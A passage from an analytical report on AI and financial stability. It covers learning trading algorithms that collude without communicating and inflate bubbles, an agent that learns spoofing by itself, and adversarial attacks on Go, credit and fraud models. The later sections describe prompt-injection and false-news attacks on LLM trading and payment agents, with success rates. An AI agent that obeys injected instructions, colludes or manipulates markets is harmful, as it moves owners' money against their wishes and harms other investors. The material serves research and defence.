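which means when p is above 30%.

Suppose the system has strength s, meaning that it collapses if the share of firms that run exceeds s, and each firm observes s with a small error. A firm at the tipping point cannot tell how many others will run, and a standard result in game theory is that it should treat every share from zero to 100% as equally likely. It therefore puts the probability of collapse at 1 − s, and it runs if that probability is above 30%, which means s is below 70%. A system that could survive the exit of 65% of its firms collapses anyway, because nearly all of them leave.

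Now suppose AI lets firms sell so quickly that anyone who stays too long loses $13 million instead of $8 million. Firms then run when they see a 20% chance of collapse, and the system needs a strength of 80% to survive. More accurate information would not move this threshold. Danielsson and Uthemann also find in their own model that speed makes a crisis more likely, while more accurate information alone does not.

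They expect crises to become faster and more severe because AI systems process information well, draw on common data and act quickly. Firms would therefore reach the same decision at nearly the same moment, leaving the authorities less time to step in. These predictions are theoretical, and their strength depends on how similar the firms' systems turn out to be. If some firms' models advised them to buy when other firms pulled out, the outcome would be quite different.

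### AI speculators and trend followers

Research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School considers a more active danger, that AI traders will create price swings because they profit from them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji ran simulated markets in which algorithms learned to trade by trial and error. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that each algorithm keeps a table of the payoff it expects from every action in every situation and updates it after each attempt.

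In their earlier simulations, these algorithms ended up trading less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their joint profits. When prices contained little random noise, the algorithms learned that trading more aggressively would move the price past a threshold and lead the others to retaliate. When prices were very noisy, a few bad results led them to stop trading aggressively altogether. Goldstein calls this second route "artificial stupidity". At moderate noise levels, neither route led to collusion.

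The newer work, which Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented in October, lets the algorithms plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) adds trend followers, investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $105. The AI speculators buy together until the price passes $105, trend followers push it to $110, and the speculators sell to them before the price falls back. The trend followers lose money as a group, and no one has to deceive a particular model for this to happen.

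The algorithms found rules, based on price thresholds, that kept them coordinated without communication. They settled on creating bubbles when trend following was strong. Such a scheme should be hard to sustain, because each speculator does best by selling before the others once the bubble is large, and the others have little power to punish a defector if no large bubble forms.

Speculators can profit from trend followers without AI. De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that rational speculators can amplify the swings that trend followers cause, and *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents on automated exchanges. The Wharton work is new in showing that several traders can coordinate without making an agreement that regulators could discover.

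Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because the algorithms "do not know the difference" between a simulation and the field. That answers one common objection to laboratory experiments, but the simulated market may still be too simple. Real traders face many more competitors, work under changing rules, and cannot practise against the same opponents indefinitely. Goldstein also acknowledges that no available data show which traders use which algorithms, so researchers cannot yet check market records for this behaviour.

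### Whether language models follow the crowd

Unlike the Wharton algorithms, which start with no information about markets, language models are trained on a great deal of text about them. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this training makes language models steadier than people.

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. Herding means ignoring the clue and copying the others. The models relied on their own clues more than people had. But when the researchers explicitly instructed them to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when copying others was the best strategy.

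Henning and colleagues, in *LLM Trading* (2025), used a market game in which human players regularly produce bubbles and crashes. Language models playing the game mostly kept the price near the asset's true value and used a narrower range of strategies than people do.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found bubbles in markets of AI agents and used a language model to classify the reasons the agents gave for their trades. While the price was above the true value of 14, agents were more likely to cite momentum and deliberate speculation. Many recognised that the asset was overpriced and bet that they could sell before the price fell, as human investors have done in past bubbles. The study reports that the agents' stated reasons matched their price forecasts and trades, which makes those reasons more useful as evidence of why the agents traded.

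Differences in instructions, models and market rules could explain the conflict. The type of AI also matters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) reports that Anand and colleagues found more coordination among trial-and-error algorithms than among language models, whose behaviour is more varied and harder to predict. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview (2025) about that research adds that agents which each behave well can still produce bad results as a group.

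None of these experiments establishes how similar AI traders' decisions would be in a real market. A hundred copies of one model might ignore each other's trades, and so not herd, yet all sell the same share because they interpret the same news in the same way. The narrow range of strategies that Henning and colleagues observed may therefore be a greater concern than how the models respond to other traders.

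### What officials have seen and what they expect

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described recent selling by hedge funds that had large debts and were making similar trades in several countries' government bonds. Information from market participants suggested that the selling had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The effect on other markets was limited. The Bank attributed the episode to borrowing and similar strategies, not AI. On AI, it warned that recent incidents show how difficult it is to control agents, both individually and in groups, and that firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers.

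Evidence about large-scale AI trading still comes from simulations. Klement (2026) normally avoids writing about simulated markets but made an exception in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* because AI-driven investment is not yet a major share of trading.

Hall (2024), then a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, made this difference explicit in *Monsters in the deep?*, offering a thought experiment about future trading agents "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today". In it, one agent estimates what assets are worth. It outperforms people, attracts their capital and makes prices more accurate, but leaves a market in which everyone relies on much the same analysis. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund run by Nobel laureates. Other firms copied its methods in the 1990s, and it nearly collapsed in 1998. A second agent predicts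 what other traders will do, discovers that unstable markets are the most profitable and learns to amplify shocks.

Hall recommended testing trading agents in simulated markets with other agents, training them to respect the regulator's rules, and giving them loss limits and a switch that lets people shut them down. Loss limits protect the firm that uses them, but Hall also noted that similar limits can make many firms sell at once. Hall thought AI might make markets more diverse at first and less diverse only later.

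By June 2026, officials sounded more urgent. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that the latest advances had surprised the Bank and that central banks should expect more surprises. Breeden argued that central banks need to use AI in their own work as well as manage its risks. Danielsson and Uthemann go further, proposing that the authorities' AI systems communicate directly with those of private firms.

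Brunnermeier's paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August is openly speculative. He expects AI's benefits to outweigh its dangers, but his main worry is that AI agents may learn to anticipate people while people cannot work out what the agents will do. In an ordinary sell-off, some investors buy because they think the price has fallen too far. If they cannot tell why it fell, they may stay away, and the price keeps falling.

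### Trading halts and human fallback

Trading halts work best against a sudden fault. On 6 May 2010, automated selling drove American share prices sharply down within minutes. American regulators found that pausing trading in a major futures contract for five seconds was enough for buyers to return and its price to recover. Many individual stocks, which the pause did not cover, kept falling for several minutes.

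Trading halts can also speed up a sell-off when traders expect a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended the rule. Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could deliberately exploit halts, by triggering one to shut out rivals or by taking positions before trading resumes.

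A market-wide halt would have done little in August 2007, because the funds' losses built up over three days in hundreds of separate stocks, while the overall market rose on two of those days. A halt would probably also miss the bubbles in the Wharton simulations, which need not involve a sudden crash. Brunnermeier suggests replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions held at partly random times, which would make it harder for colluding algorithms to detect which one had stopped colluding and retaliate against it.

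The aim in a run is to make staying less dangerous. A halt alone may do the opposite, since a firm that fears being locked in has more reason to leave early. Danielsson and Uthemann have doubts about halts and propose emergency lending that starts automatically. In the simplified game, suppose such lending cuts the loss from staying in a collapse from $8 million to $3 million. Firms then run only if they see more than a 60% chance of collapse, and the system survives as long as its strength is above 40%. The drawback is that firms may take more risk if they know the lending is coming. Brunnermeier raises this concern about central-bank support in general.

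Shutting down the AI traders would stop a faulty program, but it could also remove most of the market's buyers and sellers at once. Algorithms do most of the trading that lets others buy or sell quickly, and Brunnermeier doubts that people could replace them. The paper therefore proposes a separate market for slow, simple orders that would stay open if the AI market failed. People would keep their trading skills by using this second market every day. Trading would be less efficient in normal times, because splitting buyers and sellers between two markets makes it harder to match them.

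A separate market would contain a technical failure better than it would contain a panic. Investors in both markets would own the same shares, and those in the slower market could see prices collapsing in the faster one. They might refuse to buy, or start selling too, as people did in many crises before AI existed.

Requiring a person to approve large trades might stop a single wildly mistaken order, but it would not have stopped the selling of August 2007, when each fund had a sensible reason to reduce its own risk. Frequent requests for approval also encourage people to approve without looking, and someone who cannot understand the reason for a trade has little basis for refusing it. The person approving the trade would then be legally responsible for it without having real control over it.

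## How people game credit, fraud and trading models

Market changes can make a trading model fail without anyone intending it. But some people study a particular model to find the cases it gets wrong. Experiments with the board game Go have shown that they don't have to be better than the model at its task.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Programs overtook the best human players in about 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, by training another program solely to beat it. This adversary could get the KataGo network's output for any position, as anyone who runs a copy can, but had no access to the network's internal settings. Training the adversary took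 about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play at a level much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of games.

Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that a human player would easily spot. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detected the threat only one move before losing the ring, so its estimate gave no useful warning. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program run by someone else.

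KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. This is a form of adversarial training, where a model trains on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The updated program almost never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this defense and two others.

The repair by KataGo's developer was the first to fail. After more training, the old adversary raised its win rate from 0% back to 92% with a slight variation on the same trick. Another adversary won 91% of games with a trick that didn't involve rings. The developer then added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but a later adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move.

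Tseng and colleagues also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. The final program reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, won 81% of games. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that this adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the program examined eight times as many positions. Examining more positions helped less against the adversary from the ninth round, which won 42% of games when the program examined 65,000 positions per move.

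Replacing KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that learns by playing copies of itself seldom faces an opponent that plays differently.

These tests only go up to the May 2024 version of KataGo, which has continued to train since. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). But Shin had a two-stone head start and won the deciding game by playing safely, so the match mainly tested skill. The researcher who used the ring trick had won while giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

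Building a robust model for Go should be easy. The rules never change, each turn allows a limited set of moves, and the programs train against an opponent that is trying to win. Most credit models, by contrast, train only on records of past borrowers. But few applicants can practise against a lender's model millions of times, so the Go results do not show how often attacks on lenders would succeed.

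### When gaming is worth the cost

Most people who game a credit model simply want a loan. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set out the standard theory of their behaviour in *Strategic Classification* (2016). A lender announces its rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change the features the rule uses. Let g be what approval is worth to someone who would otherwise be refused, and c(x, x′) the cost of changing that person's features from x to x′. The applicant makes the change if the lender would approve x′ and

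g > c(x, x′)

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600. A loan is worth $305 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point costs $10. Anyone with a score from 570 to 599 will then pay to reach 600, since it costs them at most $300. Someone at 569 won't, because the $310 they would have to spend is more than the loan is worth.

The effect on the lender depends on how applicants raised their scores. Suppose people who score 570 to 599 have a 14% chance of default, and people who score 600 have an 8% chance. One applicant reaches 600 by borrowing money from a relative for a week, which makes a bank balance look healthier but leaves the chance of default at 14%. Another reaches 600 by paying off an expensive debt, which lowers the chance of default to 8%. If a repaid loan earns $80 and a default costs $600, as in the earlier lending example, the lender loses an average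 of $15.20 on applicants like the first and earns an average of $25.60 on applicants like the second.

Both applicants have the same score, so the lender cannot tell them apart until it sees whether they repay. If equal numbers of gamers and genuine borrowers have a score of 600, the default rate at that score is 11% and the average profit is $5.20 per loan. If gamers outnumber genuine borrowers by two to one, the default rate is 12% and the lender loses an average of $1.60 per loan. Retraining would then raise the model's risk estimate for a score of 600, which would also hurt the genuine borrowers.

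Hardt and colleagues show that a lender that expects gaming can often do better by changing its rule in advance. Here it could raise the cutoff to 630. Only people with an original score of 600 or more could then reach it, so the lender would approve exactly the people it wanted.

But everyone who started between 600 and 629 now has to spend up to $300 on changes that make them no safer. An honest applicant with 610 who doesn't know how to game the score gets refused. Someone who can game it for $5 a point could start at 570 and get in. Milli and colleagues found in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that a stricter rule protects the institution by burdening people who deserve approval more heavily.

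A better rule would reward paying off debt and ignore a bank balance padded with borrowed money. To write such a rule, the lender has to know which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it. Miller, Milli and Hardt showed in 2020 that designing rules that encourage real improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect. Ordinary lending records seldom make that possible.

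### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a large field experiment in Kenya that tested a rule designed to resist gaming. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that base credit decisions partly on how people use their phones. The researchers built an app that imitated these lenders. It recorded how participants used their phones and paid them rewards based on that use.

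The researchers first paid people to change individual habits, which showed how hard each one was to fake. Outgoing calls and messages, for example, were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. The researchers then used these results to set the rule's weight for each habit, and told some participants how the rule worked.

A simple version of their model explains why costs matter. Suppose each extra unit of some behaviour raises a person's reward by β dollars, and changing the behaviour by m units costs ½κm² dollars, where κ is larger for people who find it harder to change. The most profitable change is

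m = β / κ

If β is 2, a person with κ = 1 changes the behaviour by two units and a person with κ = 0.2 changes it by ten. Because these amounts differ, the lender can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from everyone, and the behaviour now partly measures how good each person is at gaming. Lowering β reduces this distortion, so a rule that resists gaming gives less weight to habits that some people can change easily.

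This protection has a cost in accuracy. An ordinary model uses whichever weights best fit the original data, so any other weights fit that data less well. Suppose the ordinary rule has an average squared error of 100 when nobody games it and 150 when everybody does, while the resistant rule has an error of 110 in both cases. If the ordinary rule's error rises steadily with the share of people who game it, the resistant rule is better once more than a fifth of them do. (These numbers are invented.)

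In the experiment, the rules designed to resist gaming outperformed those from standard machine learning. But the participants earned rewards and had no loan to repay. Real borrowers might try harder to game a rule, because a loan can be worth much more to them than those rewards. They could also share methods for years after learning how the rule works.

### Altering a case and corrupting the training data

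Security researchers divide attacks on models according to when they happen. In evasion, the attacker alters a case that a finished model is about to judge, as the applicant with the borrowed bank balance did. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that it later misjudges cases nobody has altered. (Hidden instructions in text that AI agents read are a separate kind of attack.)

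Financial systems limit what an attacker can do. A loan applicant can misstate their income but cannot easily rewrite a credit bureau's record of missed payments. A company's accounts have to balance, so one false figure requires another to match it. A trader who places a misleading order can lose money if someone accepts it.

Poisoning a credit model from outside is slow and expensive because the false cases have to look like real loans. If a group repaid 1,000 three-year loans to make an unusual type of applicant look safe, it would add 36,000 monthly payments to the records. That is 0.04% of the nearly 82 million repayment events on which Upstart trained its personal-loan model, too few to noticeably affect the model's average accuracy. But if almost no genuine borrowers were of that type, the model would learn about it mainly from the group's loans.

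Retraining a model gives attackers more chances to poison its training data. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that add misleading cases over successive updates, gradually moving the line between cases the model approves and cases it rejects. A lender that retrains often to keep up with the economy therefore needs to check where its new data came from.

Attackers can corrupt a model more directly when several banks train it together without pooling their customers' records. Each bank sends in changes to the model instead of data, so a dishonest or hacked bank can send harmful changes. Zeng and colleagues cover attacks that plant a trigger, a hidden pattern that affects the model's decision whenever it appears in a case. The model may behave normally on all other cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

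### Company accounts that fool a fraud score

Investors and regulators use formulas to find companies that may be falsifying their accounts. One of the best known, the M-score, combines eight ratios from two years of accounts. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation. Business students used the M-score to raise doubts about the energy company Enron a year before it collapsed.

A company suspected of fraud writes its own accounts and can look up the M-score formula used to check them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such a company could gain, using 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed cases of fraud. The software tried to raise earnings per share and lower the M-score at the same time. It altered items in the accounts by up to 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%,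 while keeping the related totals consistent.

The two aims conflict because inflating earnings usually makes the accounts look more suspicious. The software achieved both in at most 13% of company-years when it targeted only higher earnings, compared with 49% to 66% when it targeted whichever aim was further from being met.

Raff and colleagues say that in about half of cases a company could inflate earnings by 100% to 200% while cutting its fraud score by 15%. The study calculates these percentages in an unusual way, dividing each change by the average size of the old and new figures. Turning a $1 loss into a $1 profit therefore counts as 200%, and so does turning it into a $1 million profit. The study also counts an attack as successful if it lowers the M-score at all, even if the score stays above −1.78. The software's accounts did not have to pass an audit.

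The study shows that requiring accounts to balance is not enough to stop manipulation. It also suggests that simple models can be harder to attack. The M-score uses only a few ratios, so an attacker has fewer inputs to change, and Raff and colleagues note that attacks on image-recognition systems succeed far more often.

### Doctored loan applications

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tried to make credit models resist false applications. They used nearly 400,000 LendingClub loans and let attacks change only what an applicant might plausibly manipulate, such as income, debts, postcode and the purpose of the loan. Three of the four attacks assumed that the attacker could see inside the model and calculate how each input affected the score, which few applicants could do. The fourth corrupted entries at random and needed no access to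 the model.

The table gives the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks loans by risk, for the most complex of the three models tested. PGD and DeepFool are two of the attacks that require inside access. PGD changes inputs in many small steps within a fixed limit, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses a decision.

| Training | Honest files | PGD | DeepFool | Random corruption |
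|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| On random corruption | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| On a mixture of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The seemingly small drop from 0.905 to 0.856 had a large effect on decisions. The ordinary model caught 76% of defaulters on unaltered files but only 51% under DeepFool. Training on either PGD or random corruption did not help against the other. Training on a mixture worked best overall, which is useful for a lender that doesn't know what kind of attack to expect.

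The best results are also the least convincing. After training on PGD, the model was much better at ranking doctored files than honest ones, which is odd for a defence. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack changes files by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Their detailed results suggest a further reason. The model's accuracy on borrowers who repaid was identical with and without the three inside attacks, so apparently those attacks altered only defaulters' files and any sign of tampering identified a defaulter. In practice, many people who will repay also exaggerate their incomes.

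Adversarial training helped much less in a study where the attack could alter anyone's file. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), the attacker had full access to a small neural network that predicted defaults. The attack reduced the network's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, and adversarial training raised it only to 0.666. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and models, but it supports the suspicion that the first study overstates what a lender would gain.

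Attacks might also do more harm in a bad economy. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, trained separate models on LendingClub loans from calm and volatile periods of 2014 and 2015. The attacker could not see inside the models but could request unlimited exact scores. The attack reduced AUC by 0.045 for the calm-period model and 0.088 for the volatile-period model.

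This is weak evidence for such an important claim. Both models had a perfect AUC of 1.0 before the attack, although Shoeibi and colleagues got about 0.65 on loans from the same lender. The data probably included information available only after a loan's outcome was known. The AUC of 0.90 in the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues is also suspiciously high. The volatile periods were not a recession, and default rates barely differed between the periods, at 17.4% and 18.2%. Expected losses under attack rose slightly more in the calm period. A recession could well make it easier to push a model into a wrong decision when its borrowers are close to the cutoff, but a convincing test would need data from a real recession.

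### Orders that traders never mean to fill

Stock exchanges publish the offers to buy and sell that are waiting to be filled. Many trading models use this list, known as the order book, because a large number of buy orders often means the price is about to rise. In spoofing, a trader places orders to create a false impression of demand or supply and cancels them before anyone can accept them. The trader profits from a genuine order on the other side of the market. A spoofer doesn't need access to anyone's model and only has to expect that other traders will react to the order book.

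Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman measured the effect of spoofing in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), using a simulated market with two kinds of trader. One kind ignored the order book, while the other used it to learn which prices other traders were likely to accept. Without spoofing, learning from the book was usually profitable and made the market work better. When a spoofer joined, it could push prices in the direction it wanted, and the traders' combined gains generally fell.

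Wang and Wellman then let the traders choose their strategies again, knowing that a spoofer was present. Fewer of them used the order book, but in most versions of the market some still did, because its information was useful even when partly false. The market therefore remained open to spoofing. A firm may face the same choice with any useful signal that others can fake, since ignoring it means giving up the profit from it.

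Trading models can learn to spoof as well as be fooled by spoofing. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd put an agent that learned by trial and error into a simulated market and rewarded it only for profit, and it learned to spoof on its own. Byrd had already trained another program to recognise spoofing, using a trader scripted to spoof. When Byrd used that program to penalise the agent, it stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

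The traders in these experiments were far simpler than those in real markets. The experiments show that spoofing can work against strategies that learn from the order book, but not how much today's trading firms lose to it.

### Making attacks cost more

A defence can work by making it cost more to fool a model than the attacker would gain, even if fooling it is still possible.

**Secrecy** makes an attack harder to design. In the attack on company accounts, software that had information about a second fraud score improved both scores and raised earnings in 43% to 63% of company-years. Without that information, it did so in 27% to 37%. A regulator could therefore benefit from keeping one of its tests private.

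The protection is only partial. Although the Go adversary trained against KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs it hadn't trained against, people who understood its strategy adapted it and beat several other programs. Zeng and colleagues describe a similar danger in finance, where an attacker can build a substitute for a bank's private model, find an attack that works on the substitute and try it on the bank.

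Lenders also cannot keep everything secret, because American law requires them to tell refused applicants the main reasons. People also need some idea of the rule to become better borrowers. It may be more practical to limit how much an outsider can learn by testing the model. Baviskar's attack on the LendingClub models had to estimate the effect of each input separately at each of ten steps. For a model with 25 inputs, that would take about 260 exact scores per application. A lender that reveals only approval or refusal, and limits how often someone can apply, would block that version of the attack.

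**Features that are expensive to fake** help even when everyone knows the rule. Income is one of the easiest inputs to manipulate, so a lender can get the figures from an employer or a bank instead of from the applicant. In the example with the 600 cutoff, if gaming cost $50 a point instead of $10, it would be worthwhile only for people within six points of the cutoff, down from 30.

But people who have never had a loan often lack the features that are hardest to fake, such as a long record of repaid loans. Lenders in Kenya turned to phone data partly for this reason. A rule that relies only on well-verified features may keep out people who game the model, but also refuse many good borrowers.

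Adversarial training works against attacks that resemble those in the training data. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of guaranteed robustness, describes a cycle in which each defence blocks particular attacks and researchers then find others that get around it. The Go experiments followed the same pattern. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computing to reach a given win rate after KataGo's extra training. A similar increase could deter someone trying to get a $500 loan, but it would not stop a determined criminal group with a lot to gain.

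**Penalties** add a further cost. If an attacker expects to be caught with probability q and then pay F, the attack is worthwhile only when

g > c + qF

Suppose a spoofer makes $10,000 per attempt and has no other costs. To make spoofing unprofitable, the penalty has to exceed $5 million if the authorities catch one attempt in 500, but only $200,000 if they catch one in 20. American law has banned spoofing explicitly since 2010, and in 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in the markets for precious metals and US government debt. The ban requires an intent to cancel the order, and that intent may be hard to prove when an algorithm like Byrd's has learned the tactic without being told to.

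Penalties work better in trading than in consumer lending, because exchanges record every order and can trace it to a firm that can pay a fine. A lender may spend more on pursuing one false application than the loan was worth. Moving money between accounts to improve a credit score may not be illegal, and when someone applies under a stolen name, the lender doesn't know whom to punish.

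## How false information and hidden instructions mislead AI agents that handle money

Anyone who wants to game a credit model has to change one of its fixed set of inputs, whereas an agent built on a language model reads whatever text its task brings in, much of it written by strangers. Ordinary investors already use such agents. The American broker Robinhood lets customers connect them to their accounts and had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of fifteen published designs for trading agents.

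### One decision, from news to order

Suppose an investor asks an agent to manage $30,000 of shares. To decide, the agent gathers prices, company reports, news and social-media posts. Anyone can publish a false story or put text meant for AI agents on a web page. Exchange prices are harder to falsify, although spoofing can distort the list of waiting orders.

The agent then looks up its notes on earlier decisions, such as why it bought a share. An outsider usually can't edit these notes, but if the agent accepted a false story earlier, it may have recorded it as fact. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven designs and found that four save notes or reference documents and reuse them without checking their contents.

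Next, the language model reads the owner's instructions together with everything the agent has gathered, and decides what to do. An outsider can't change the model or the owner's instructions, but the model reads the outsider's text alongside those instructions. Software then sends the order to a broker. Without the account's password, an outsider can influence the order only through the earlier stages, so a limit on orders protects the account whichever of those stages went wrong.

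A payment agent works in much the same way. It reads an invoice and the emails about it, looks up the supplier, decides whether the bill is due and sends the money. Here the outsider may have written the invoice, the emails or both.

### False information and prompt injection

Suppose the payment agent receives an email that seems to come from a supplier but gives a thief's bank account as the supplier's new one. This false information might also fool a careful clerk, and criminals were deceiving companies this way long before AI agents existed.

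Suppose a genuine-looking invoice also contains an instruction for any AI reading it to pay someone else. A clerk would know that instructions in an invoice carry no authority. An agent that obeys has fallen for prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of text. A traditional payment program has separate fields for the command and the amount, and nothing typed in the amount field can become a command. Developers of language models mark which parts of the text come from the owner and which come from a web page or a file, and they train the model to follow only the owner's instructions. But the model learns this from examples, so it can get an unfamiliar case wrong.

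False information and hidden instructions need different defences, because an agent that never obeyed instructions from strangers could still believe false information from them. Some attacks combine the two, for example by forging a record that a manager has already approved a payment. Such a record might also deceive a person.

### How often hidden instructions succeed

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested prompt injection under fairly realistic conditions in early 2026. They ran OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer, with working email and chat accounts and a real cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. They used 169 attacks meant to make the agent do things such as send cryptocurrency, reveal wallet details or switch off the computer's firewall. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models the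 agent used. The table shows results for three of the models.

| Where the agent met the attack | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% | 12% |
| A file on the computer | 50 | 0% | 34% | 30% |
| Links to shared code | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| An online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 27.2% | 29.6% |

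Every group-chat attack worked on every model, at least partly because of the software around the models. OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in a group chat to the model under the same label as its owner's requests. Email and web pages had a different label, and the models resisted attacks from those sources much better.

Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Without them, the attack success rate would have been 1.9%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind the researchers included, and a real attacker who knew about the weakness would use group chats every time. The rates are also rough. Another language model judged the outcomes, though with checks for real effects such as emails and transfers, and only four attacks used links to shared code.

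Developers' own results vary just as much with the setting. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and repeated attempts were far more likely to succeed.

Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, an outside AI security company. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's report on the model, states that attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released two updates, most recently the version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these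 rates don't describe its current models.

A rate of 0.41% would still mean about four successes in every 1,000 attacks, and it applies to coding, not payments. Other companies' models may be much weaker. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which adaptive attacks succeeded 63% of the time when transferred to GPT-5.4 and 93% of the time when transferred to Gemini 3 Pro. The tests differ too much to rank the companies by these numbers. A bank would need to test its own agent with the software and sources of text it will use.

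### False news and trading decisions

False information can be more effective than hidden instructions against an agent whose job is to act on news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared the two on a simple trading agent. The agent decided whether to buy, sell or hold 15 American stocks, using real historical prices. An attack counted as successful if it changed the decision or the number of shares.

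False information changed 62% of decisions and injected instructions changed 14%. The agent's owner had told it to trade on news, so a false story could change its decisions without making it disobey anyone. Two invented reports of executive scandals changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run.

The agent judged these reports mostly by how they were written. In a follow-up test on single stocks, one of the same claims had no effect when it lacked a named source or any sign of urgency. Real breaking news has both features, so a filter that removed reports with them would remove it too.

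Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The attacks also misled newer models, though none of those is current either. Five of the strongest attacks changed 45% of GPT-5's decisions, about the same as for the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false report when the test labelled it as adversarial, but the same reports changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines.

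The financial losses were much smaller than one might expect from the attacks' success rates. The researchers replayed two months of trading in six stocks, using $10,000 of the investor's money and another $10,000 in borrowing. A single false report made little difference to the final balance. Repeated false bad news cost an average of $309. Repeated false good news left accounts $1,309 better off on average, largely because one of the stocks rose sharply. The attacker could control the agent's trades but not how the market moved afterward. The investor still took on more risk, since the account's largest fall from its peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average.

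These results come from a backtest with no live money. The agent could not look anything up, and the researchers did not test what happens when genuine news contradicts the false report. An agent that could search for a second source might do better, but it would also read more text from strangers, which could mislead it too.

### When hundreds of agents believe the same story

One misled agent hardly affects a market, but many agents may read the same post. Wang and Saxena tested what would happen if hundreds did, as part of their review of trading designs. They used three small, fast models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most such studies used much older models, though the developers of these three have since released others.

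Each model managed 300 shares in a company and sometimes saw an invented, unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, almost always the entire holding. All three also sold every time they saw a version of the fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

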